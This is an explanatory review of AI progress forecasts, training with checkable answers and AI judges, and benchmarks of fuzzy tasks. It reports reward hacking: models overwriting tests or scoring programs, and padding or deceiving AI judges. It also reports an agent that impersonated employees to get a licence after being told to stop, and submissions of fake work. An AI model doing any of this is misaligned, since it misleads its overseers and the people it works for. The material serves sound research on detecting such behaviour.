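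Smith reports that discussions of AI safety in San Francisco now centre on whether to "pace the frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used that phrase in the title of a November proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Among other measures, the proposal would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If three such models separate today's AI from superintelligence, the waits would total six to nine months. The real delay would be shorter, because research could continue with the older models. A forecast of late 2027 would move to the first half or middle of 2028.

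Christiano told Patel that companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal the technology partway through an intelligence explosion, and the American companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their models going wrong. This pause has no fixed length. If computing power supplies half of ordinary progress and keeps growing, models would still improve at about half the ordinary pace during the pause. A one-year pause would delay progress by about nine months compared with continuing at today's pace, which is twice the ordinary one.

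Kokotajlo wants AI companies to slow down substantially, which could require an international treaty. A treaty could delay superintelligence for years, or for as long as governments enforced it. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. But on Patel's podcast, both agreed that anyone who thinks a treaty will be necessary should want the US to stop antagonising China now.

So the mildest of these proposals would barely change a forecast, but a treaty could make the forecast irrelevant. None of them is evidence that superintelligence is technically harder to build.

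### Superintelligence and its effects have different dates

Williams distinguishes three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Someone can accept the first two and reject the third, so people who say that AI will take decades to change the world may not be disputing when superintelligence will arrive.

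Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, focus mainly on the third. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but think people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. In medicine, their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients.

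Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and seven to test. If AI made discovery instantaneous, new drugs would arrive after seven years instead of twelve, only 1.7 times as fast. If trials also took half as long, drugs would arrive 3.4 times as fast. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want more work on shortening trials, including work on the barriers to testing drugs in computer simulations.

The same AI would speed up some fields much more than others. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) models the effect on a field using the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. A hospital can't introduce an improvement the same day it is developed, as a software company can. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the use of AI in safety-critical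 areas lags decades behind its invention.

People disagree about how long the gap will last as much as they disagree about when superintelligence will arrive. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, asks readers to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On the fastest view, superhuman AI follows within months and then invents technologies that would have taken people centuries. On a slower view, AI first has to automate physical work, including the production of its own chips, and the transformation takes years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt AI's catastrophic risks expect no such acceleration, even if they expect "AGI" soon.

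The argument that institutions will slow progress is strongest for effects that need cooperation from doctors, regulators and customers, and much weaker for an AI that acts without their permission. Christiano argued to Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people little chance of controlling it. In that case the most important effect, the loss of human control, could come within months of superintelligence, while hospitals were still running trials of its first drugs.

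## Why are tasks with checkable answers easier to train?

If developers can check a task's answers automatically, they can let a model attempt it thousands of times and score every attempt almost for free. The model can also run the same check while it works to find and fix its mistakes. With fuzzy tasks, developers have to score attempts using human opinions, AI judges or real-world results that arrive late. A model trained this way sometimes learns to satisfy the judge instead of doing the task well.

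### How the training works

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out a common form of reinforcement learning in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem. They differ because it picks each word partly at random.
2. A program scores each answer, for example giving 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation.
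4. It then adjusts the model so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

Suppose two out of eight attempts pass. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes everything in the successful answers more likely, including parts that didn't help them succeed. Over many problems, the effects on irrelevant parts roughly cancel out, while the effects on useful patterns add up.

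If all eight attempts fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing. Rad and colleagues therefore argue that this kind of training can strengthen approaches the model already finds occasionally, but can't reliably create new ones. Fast checking matters a lot when successes are rare. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a program that checks one attempt per second will find a success in about 17 minutes on average, while an expert who needs an hour per attempt would take about six months of full-time work.

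The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), says this depends on how far an AI can "practice" something. To practice, the model has to be able to start again, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each.

Automatic checks have loopholes too. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that passed coding tests by overwriting the tests or changing the scoring program. But developers can often close such loopholes once they find them, for example by running the tests where the model can't reach them.

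### The same check helps the model at work

In the Redwood Research post on very large software tasks, Greenblatt argues that easy checking helps developers train a model and helps the finished model do tasks. The model can write tests, run its program against them, fix whatever fails and repeat this for as long as its budget lasts. It may still make poor decisions, but few of them ruin the project.

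Detecting mistakes can make a large difference in a long project. Suppose a project has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If any mistake ruins the project and the model can't detect mistakes, it succeeds 0.6% of the time (0.95^100). If a test catches 99% of the mistakes and the model can redo those steps, it succeeds about 95% of the time and has to redo about five steps.

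Greenblatt thinks this is why time horizons on such tasks have been growing faster than exponentially. A model that could notice and fix every mistake could finish a project of any length, so at some point each doubling of the horizon becomes easier than the last.

Some tasks have answers that can be checked only during training. A developer can train a model on questions about last year's elections, because the results are known. When the model later forecasts next year's election, it can't look up the answer and try again.

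### How much better are models at easily checked software tasks?

In March 2026, Greenblatt estimated that time horizons were 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. By that estimate, a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of 240 hours, or six working weeks, on the easily checked ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes METR's original set, which combined two existing collections with 66 shorter new tasks.

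The estimate is rough. Greenblatt put the horizon on easily checked tasks between a month and several years, and thought the factor could plausibly be well over 100. Greenblatt based the estimate on a handful of demonstrations, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself, and not on a large set of timed tasks. The horizon at 90% success was much shorter, probably hours or days. Better software for organising the AIs' work might improve their results on METR's tasks too, but Greenblatt thought most of the gap came from the tasks themselves.

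Greenblatt's own tests included two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 person-years. After an hour or two of written guidance, the AIs did 3 to 12 months of useful work, at most about a third of either project. In one project, their program matched or nearly beat a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. In the other, the program seemed likely to end up impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. The AIs often chose the wrong priorities or stopped too early, and Greenblatt had to remind them to continue.

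They did much worse on a difficult AI research task, even though its results were also easy to check. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mainly because they were bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue. They spent most of their time on small adjustments. So checkable results help a model improve an approach, but it still needs a good approach to start from.

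*MirrorCode*, a more systematic test that Epoch AI developed with METR, supports the claim about large software tasks. The AI must rebuild an existing program, without seeing its source code, so that the new version produces exactly the same output. It can run the original program and test its own version any number of times. Epoch AI keeps about a third of the tests hidden to stop the AI from memorising the right outputs.

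Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program in 14 hours for $251, passing all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks this would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 466* that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% on the benchmark. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 scored 56%, though every model failed the most complex tasks.

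The models may remember some of the original programs from pretraining. Epoch AI considers this unlikely to explain most of the results, since models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others that they had memorised. A bigger limitation is that the models can settle any question about what the new program should do by checking the original, which is almost never possible in ordinary work. In *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, someone replying from METR's side admits that MirrorCode turned out not to be very representative of the tasks already in METR's benchmark.

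### What developers use when there is no automatic check

One substitute is human preference. People pick the better of two answers, and developers train a second model to predict their choices. This model can score far more answers than people could read. But *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that such models often base their scores on superficial features, such as length or formatting.

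People's approval can also be a bad guide to quality. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. The company thinks the ratings and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited this behaviour. Before the release, OpenAI had trusted good results from a small user trial over the judgment of some expert testers, who felt that something was slightly off.

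Another option is a rubric, which is a list of things a good answer should contain or avoid. Gunjal and colleagues had an AI write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. A second AI then judged the answers. In one version of the method, each item has a weight:

score = (total weight of the items satisfied) / (total weight of all items)

Essential items have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If a rubric has one essential item, two important ones and one optional one, an answer that satisfies the essential item and one important item scores 1.7/2.7, or 0.63. An automatic check is the simplest rubric, with a single item that a program can test.

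Training with rubrics worked better than training with an AI judge's scores from 1 to 10. In one comparison on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, the model scored 36% after training with rubrics and 24% after training with the judge's scores. The AI that wrote the training rubrics could see a good reference answer to each question. When it wrote them without reference answers, the trained model scored 32%.

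Rubrics still require expertise, but only once per question rather than once per attempt. Training models on medical advice therefore takes much less expert work, since experts can usually write a good answer. Rubrics help less with choosing a research direction, because often nobody knows the right answer yet.

Developers can also train a model on questions whose answers become known later. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast events using 5,120 questions and rewarded it according to what happened. They measured its forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. On questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the model's score from 0.247 to 0.179. Predicting 50% every time would score 0.25, so the model was only slightly better than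 that before training. Afterwards it also beat a model seven times its size, which scored 0.211.

They didn't have to wait for outcomes, because they used events that had already happened and hid all later news from the model. Training used 160 batches of 32 questions. Waiting two weeks for each batch's results before starting the next would have taken more than six years. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that does wait for real events, though it can collect results on many questions at once.

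Past events can be used to train a model in forecasting because its answers don't change what happened. Research is harder because the historical record contains results only for the projects people chose. If a model proposes a new experiment, somebody has to run it to check whether the proposal was good.

### Learning to satisfy the judge

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the scoring method. The researchers trained a model on school maths problems with an automatic check, then repeated the training with a small AI judge instead. The judge's scores rose sharply, but the model's real accuracy peaked early. The model had started filling its answers with unnecessary brackets and formatting tags, which fooled the judge.

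Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied the same problem in medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained one model with a weak AI judge and another with a strong one. At regular intervals, they used three leading AI models to check whether the rubric items that the training judge had newly started crediting deserved it. The table shows how often all three rejected the credit.

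| Judge used in training | Agreement with the three models, before training | Undeserved new credit, medicine | Undeserved new credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 76–83% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge looked fairly accurate before training, when it disagreed with the three models on only 17% of the medical items. By the end of training, most of the new credit it gave was undeserved. Training reinforces whatever the judge rewards, including its mistakes, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how it will perform in training.

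This also casts some doubt on the earlier success with rubrics, because Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to evaluate them. The models may have improved on HealthBench partly by learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. Some of the improvement was probably real, since the models also improved by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a second problem that a better judge didn't solve. After training with the strong judge, the three leading models picked the new medical answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but picked the original model's answers on 78% without it. The new answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should include, which are much easier to list than every way it could go wrong. The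 evaluators were also AIs, so human experts might not have rated the new answers as poorly.

A judge model that reasons before it scores is harder to fool, but training with it can produce a worse result. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, then used them to train other models. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, the models they trained eventually got high scores from them but low scores from the larger judge. This happened with small judges of every size, and increasing their size only delayed it.

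When the small judges reasoned first, the models got high scores from the larger judge as well. On a creative writing benchmark with yet another AI judge, one small model won about 90% of its comparisons, more than Gemini 2.5. It had learned to win by deceiving AI judges with answers that didn't do what the user had asked. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers and found the same trick in all of them. The larger judge kept giving such answers high scores even after the researchers added rules against the trick.

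### Random errors and systematic errors

Despite these failures, some imperfect judges are useful. If a judge's errors are random, training takes longer but still goes in the right direction.

Suppose a judge chooses the better of two answers with probability q. Count each correct choice as +1 and each mistake as −1. The average signal from one comparison is then:

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

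A judge that is right 99% of the time gives an average signal of 0.98, and one that is right 70% of the time gives 0.40. Over n comparisons, the total signal grows in proportion to n, but random noise grows only in proportion to √n. The number of comparisons needed is therefore proportional to 1/(2q − 1)². *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) uses the same inverse-square rule for majority votes. The ratio between the two judges is:

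(0.98 / 0.40)² ≈ 6

So training with the 70% judge takes about six times as many comparisons. This assumes that most of the noise in training comes from sources other than the judge's mistakes, such as irrelevant features of the successful answers. To be 99% sure about a single pair, we would need a majority vote of about 30 independent judgements from that judge.

Needing six times as many comparisons is manageable if an AI makes them, but a much more serious obstacle if each one takes an expert an hour. If the amount of training a company can do grows fourfold each year, it will grow sixfold in a little over 15 months.

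In practice, random errors can do even less damage than this calculation suggests. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on 374 short programming problems and reversed some of the test results. Training with correct results raised its score from 0.49 to 0.89. When they reversed all the results for a randomly chosen 20% of the groups of attempts, the final score was less than one point (0.01) lower. At 30%, which leaves the same average signal as the 70% judge, it was about two points lower. At 40%, it dropped substantially. The true losses at 20% and 30% could be somewhat larger, since they repeated each run only a few times.

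Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with AI judges. The best score was 0.87 with a large judge and 0.70 with a small one, compared with 0.90 using the real tests. They ran each version once. The small judge may have made more errors, and its errors may also have been more systematic, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the lower score.

Rad and colleagues give a general condition for learning. The model improves if the judge accepts a larger share of the good answers than of the bad ones, and a smaller gap between the two shares only slows the improvement. If the shares are equal, the model learns nothing, and if the judge accepts a larger share of the bad answers, training makes the model worse. The gap can also change during training, because the model's answers change.

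Suppose a judge always prefers the longer answer. At first, it might be right 70% of the time, because longer answers tend to be more thorough. But the model can get higher scores by padding its answers, and once it does, length no longer indicates quality. Asking the judge about the same pair 30 times doesn't help, because it gives the same verdict every time.

In a small simulation, the judge accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of ordinary bad ones, but always accepts one kind of deceptive bad answer. At the start, one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Each round of training reweights each kind of answer in proportion to how often the judge accepts it.

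| Round | Good answers | Ordinary bad answers | Deceptive answers | Judge's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 79.9% | 0.1% | 34% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 90% |
| 20 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 90% |
| 50 | 51% | 0% | 49% | 95% |
| 80 | 4% | 0% | 96% | 99.6% |

The judge is quite accurate at the start, and early training improves the model a lot. Further training then leaves the model worse than it started, though the judge's acceptance rate never falls. A developer who stops at round 5 keeps the gains but can't get more from this judge. Real training is messier, but Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their weak judge. The model's HealthBench score peaked after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

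For a fuzzy skill such as research taste, judges' random errors would slow progress, while their systematic errors could stop it once the model has learned to exploit them. Most judges probably make both kinds. When researchers disagree about a proposal for idiosyncratic reasons, their errors are random and tend to cancel out if developers ask enough of them. But asking more researchers won't help if they all overrate fashionable topics.

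### Can developers prevent it?

Developers can reduce the problem by using a stronger judge, which greatly cut undeserved credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. They can also limit how training changes the model. In the school maths experiment, two such methods prevented most of the cheating, and with one of them, a weaker judge achieved the same result as a stronger judge alone.

Knowing when the cheating starts also helps. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give judges known biases so that they can see when a model begins to exploit those biases. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second, stronger judge from a different family of models to grade the answers every 20 training steps. If the two judges' scores diverge, the model is probably exploiting the first judge.

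A second judge is useful only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, and Liu and colleagues' model fooled judges from different companies. For the fuzziest tasks, developers may not have a better judge, since even experts disagree.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They measure how much the model's answers would change if it were given the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires, and when it stops shrinking, real improvement has usually stopped too. In all their main experiments, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the peak in the three leading models' scores. Developers could use this sign to decide when to stop training, but they would still need a better judge or rubric to improve the model further.

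## How fast are models improving at fuzzy tasks?

Models are improving quickly at almost every fuzzy task that researchers have measured. Their performance on these tasks seems to be between a few months and two years behind their performance on comparable checkable tasks. It is much less clear whether this lag is growing, and nearly all the tests leave out the fuzziest kinds of work.

In a December 2026 survey of the evidence, Todd concludes that AI is "just a couple of years behind" on tasks that are harder to verify. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing might be improving more slowly than average, but thinks they are probably still improving fast. The table shows some of the main results that have an earlier score for comparison.

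| Task | Judge | Earlier result | Latest result | How fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating philosophical arguments | Agreement with experts | 9% less error than guessing (model from late 2023) | 54% less (August 2025) | Very, though experts often agree about single arguments |
| Freelance projects | Human evaluators | 2.5% acceptable (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | Partly: the instructions are clear, but quality is a matter of opinion |
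| Short professional tasks | People at first, now AI | Beat professionals about 40% of the time (September 2025) | Lost to them less than 5% of the time (July 2026) | Slightly |
| Running a simulated vending machine | Money at the end | $1,000 (mid-2025) | $10,000 (mid-2026) | Partly: the score is exact, but good decisions pay off slowly |

### Judging arguments

Nobody can check a model's answer to whether people have free will. But philosophers on both sides of a dispute often recognise the same arguments as important, even if they never agree on the conclusion. LMCA, the benchmark in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), therefore compares a model's ratings of critiques with those of experts. The model reads a text that defends a position, along with a critique of it, and rates how good the critique is.

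One text in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is a poor objection because the premise only describes what somebody believes. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique, which the experts rated at 0.95 or above, is that anyone who asserts the second premise is already endorsing Aunt Dahlia's moral views.

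The 2025 scores measure how often a model ranks two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, with bigger mistakes counting for more. Random guessing gives an error of 0.173. GPT-3.5 scored 0.158, hardly better than guessing, and GPT-5 scored 0.080. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, from August 2026, reports 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8, but that figure comes from a small evaluation and isn't directly comparable with the 2025 scores.

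*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) combines LMCA with two tests that are easier to check. One detects contradictions, such as a model giving "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The other, DTBench, has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, each with an objectively correct answer. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best combined score, 73.6 out of 100. The best combined scores had risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. The realistic maximum is about 91, because the experts' ratings are inconsistent. LMCA alone is now scored by the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts', and Epoch AI gives its estimated ceiling as 0.85.

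One researcher rated nearly all the arguments, so a high LMCA score partly reflects agreement with that person. But where several people rated the same argument, they agreed with one another much more than the models agreed with them. A more important limit is that the index measures only how well models judge arguments, and a model could do that well without being able to think of new ones.

Progress is much harder to see in TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety research proposals. Baig and colleagues report scores from about 41% to 60%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. Guessing would give 50%. Because the benchmark has only 92 pairs of proposals, a model that guesses has about a 4% chance of doing as well as Claude Fable 5. If 18 models guessed, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one would do this well.

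Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions, scoring 69%, so it probably has some ability. But Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best models at general agentic work, scored close to chance. The benchmark can't yet show how fast models are improving. Todd cites another test, in which models design efficient experiments. Progress on it accelerated in early 2026, but a computer can measure those results.

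### Freelance projects and office work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested AI on 240 projects of the kind clients pay freelancers to do online, such as 3D models, architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Evaluators compared the AI's work with the professional's to decide whether a reasonable client would accept it, and they agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

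In October 2025, the best AI produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a rise to 16.1% by July 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a score of 41.3% for that model in November. A score of 100% would exceed ordinary human performance, since a second freelancer wouldn't match the first one's work every time.

Some of the improvement came from better use of the models and more spending on each project. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that in the July tests a second AI inspected the work as a demanding client would, and sent it back for changes until it approved the result or the money ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models.

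More than half of the year's gain came with a single release. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, and about ten weeks later Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Anthropic calls Fable 5.2 its best model for designing objects, and its score on a test of reading charts rose from 44.8% to 73.4%. Many of the freelance projects are visual, so better vision may explain much of the jump. If so, the jump is weak evidence that models are getting better at strategy or research.

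Fable 5 did much better on another test in July 2026, OpenAI's GDPval, which consists of well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions. According to Wiblin, judges preferred a professional's answer to Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. In the same month, Fable 5 produced acceptable work on only 16.1% of the freelance projects.

The results probably differ because GDPval's tasks are narrow pieces of a job, whereas the freelance projects are complete commissions, and because AI graders judged GDPval's recent answers, whereas people judged the answers when it came out. Wiblin is still confident that models have improved a lot, because less than a year earlier the AI graders preferred the professionals' answers.

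On a harder test, AA-Briefcase, models have to do a month of office work using thousands of disorganised files. Fable 5 met every requirement in only about 3% of the tasks, though it may have met many of the requirements in the others. A later version of the test gives credit for each requirement separately, and the best score on it was 66.1%.

Models have also improved at legal work from a low starting point. OpenAI's models went from 0% on the legal benchmark Harvey LAB in March 2026 to about 16% in November. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 6.7% on the same benchmark in September. Todd adds that spending on AI for law roughly tripled during 2026. This spending is useful evidence that the models help lawyers, but it doesn't show which parts of the work the models do well.

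Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January 2026. Four months later, he said that agents were doing in hours or days work that used to take people with master's degrees and doctorates weeks or months. Todd says that a year ago models made too many spreadsheet errors to be useful for financial modelling. Such errors are fairly easy to check, and fixing them could make models far more useful without improving their judgement about, say, what profit margin a business can expect.

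### Stories and books

Newer models have tended to do better when people compare creative writing from two models on the site Text Arena, although Claude Opus 4.8 was a step back. These comparisons are only between models, so they don't show how close any of them is to a good human writer. Todd also cites a *New York Times* quiz in which readers preferred AI text to writing by authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin more than half the time. The quiz used passages that readers can judge quickly, so it doesn't show whether a model can write a good novel, which depends on how hundreds of pages fit together.

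Sales figures give evidence about whole books. According to Todd, about 20% of books in 2026 were more than a quarter AI-generated, and they brought in about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. AI can therefore help produce books that people buy, but on these figures these books earned on average about 44% as much as other books. Revenue also depends on prices and marketing, so it isn't a direct measure of quality.

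Cotra is less impressed with models' writing. In January 2026, Cotra published predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, then scored them in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). Cotra judged that AI could probably already make a simple two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones people buy, but clearly couldn't make a ten-hour text adventure as good as one of Cotra's favourites. Cotra also called AI agents' writing "poor" and thought they might not be able to explain a new mathematical result well enough for a top journal, even if they could prove it.

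Scores from AI judges are weak evidence of progress on fuzzy tasks. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a small model beat most of its rivals on a creative writing benchmark by learning to deceive the judge.

### Shops, cafés and events

The company Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. According to Wiblin, the café's agent, Mona, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to have outdoor seating, but it made up the floor plan in the application. It sometimes missed the deadline for ordering supplies, which left the café without coffee or food, and it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them.

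In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. These losses are weaker evidence than they seem, since many new cafés run by people also fail, and nobody ran the same café with a human manager for comparison. Wiblin counts the fact that the café works at all as a partial success. The shop's agent was fairly good at daily operations but did almost no long-term planning.

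The café is also one of the few sources of evidence on social judgement. Mona manages the baristas over Slack and does an acceptable job. But it impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and after being told to stop, it tried again using another employee's name. More social skill would fix this if the agent couldn't recognise that it was unacceptable, but not if the agent had learned to pursue its goal anyway, and it's hard to tell which was the case.

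The AI Village, a project that gives groups of models real-world goals, has had similarly modest results. Its agents raised $2,000 for charity and organised a park event that 23 people attended. Earlier models lost track of what they were doing and needed people to step in. Newer ones spend too much time planning and not enough acting.

Simulations are easier to compare over time. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and tries to earn as much as possible by running a vending machine. The best models' final balance grew tenfold in a year, to about $10,000, but Vending-Bench 2 estimates that a good human player could make more than $60,000. At that rate of growth, models would pass $60,000 in about nine months, in spring 2027. However, some newer models earn less because their developers trained them to avoid ruthless tactics, so a lower score doesn't always mean less skill.

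Forecasting, like running a business, has slow feedback, though forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Turtel and colleagues found that training on past events can make a small model forecast better than one seven times its size. This was the effect of one training method rather than a trend across model generations, but it suggests that models can improve at a task despite slow feedback if developers can find enough past examples.

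### Why the tests miss the hardest part

Researchers usually have to make a fuzzy task less fuzzy before they can score it. Mazeika and colleagues left out freelance work that involves dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. LMCA tests models on arguments instead of conclusions. TASTE keeps only pairs of proposals that received clearly different quality scores from researchers who were confident in those scores.

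Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* compares benchmark design to searching under a streetlight, because researchers choose clean tasks with clear endings so that they can run benchmarks quickly and regularly. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on the freelance projects and GDPval to rise along with AI's real usefulness. But they say even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained.

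As a result, most of the evidence is about tasks that take a lot of time or money to judge, and much less is about tasks on which good judges disagree. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* predicts that AI will automate the first kind much sooner than the others. If that's right, rising benchmark scores could overstate how fast models are improving at tasks like company strategy.

The judges can be wrong as well. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested whether the AI model Qwen 3.6-27B could recognise critiques that an expert considered almost worthless. The model gave a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of those written by AI and 10% of those written by people. It may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good reasoning. Another possible reason is that the dataset's creators had picked AI-written critiques that were difficult for AI judges.

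AI judges did badly on the freelance projects too. 新智元 reports that they overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. They still ranked the models roughly correctly. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. An AI that isn't good at using design software can't do the project well or properly inspect somebody else's work.

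Polished writing can influence human judges too. LMCA's raters couldn't see who had written each critique, but it was often obvious when a model had. Long critiques by the researchers were nearly always strong, while a disproportionate share of the models' critiques were weak. A model could therefore score quite well by recognising the writer's style.

Other problems make models look worse than they are. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving the same research task to 12 models from a three-year period. When scored only on whether they succeeded, the models seemed to gain the ability suddenly, but a more detailed score showed steady progress from much earlier. The 0% on Harvey LAB in March 2026 may also have hidden a lot of nearly finished work.

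Models may also have abilities that a simple prompt doesn't bring out. Training the Qwen model on only 262 expert-rated critiques reduced its error on new ones from 0.111 to 0.053. The model could probably already tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, and the training likely taught it to use that ability in its ratings, since 262 examples are probably too few to teach it much philosophy.

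### How far behind are fuzzy skills?

The closest comparison comes from conceptual reasoning, because the same researchers tested a checkable skill and a fuzzy one in related subjects. By August 2026, Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly, while the best models were still well below the ceiling at rating arguments. Cooper and colleagues expect scores on rating arguments to start approaching the ceiling in about August 2027. Todd extends a trend from 2023 and expects models to match experts in the first half of 2028. These forecasts put the fuzzy skill one to two years behind the checkable one, or further if models mastered the decision theory questions before August 2026.

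The freelance projects suggest a shorter lag, of about eight months. The odds of success (successes per failure) rose from 0.026 to 0.70 in just over a year, doubling about every 2.6 months. At that rate, AI should succeed at half of the projects by around the end of 2026. The projects typically take people 11.5 hours. METR put Opus 4.5's time horizon on software tasks at just under five hours in late 2025. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would have reached 11.5 hours by about April 2026.

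Matching the tasks by length is crude, though. According to 新智元, software tasks are harder for AI if they take people longer, but this rule doesn't hold for the freelance projects.

Greenblatt's estimates for Redwood Research, from March 2026, give two further comparisons. Time horizons on ordinary work inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, which in turn were about 20 times shorter than on the most easily checked software. The gaps convert into time as follows:

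lag = log₂(ratio of the horizons) × doubling time

With a doubling time of four months, being two or three times behind means a lag of four to six months. Ordinary company work was 40 to 60 times behind the most easily checked software, which means a lag of 21 to 24 months.

| Fuzzier work | Compared with | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks at AI companies | METR's software tasks | 4–6 months |
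| Freelance projects | METR's software tasks of similar length | 8 months |
| Rating conceptual arguments | Decision theory questions with right answers | 1–2 years |
| Ordinary tasks at AI companies | The most easily checked software | 2 years |

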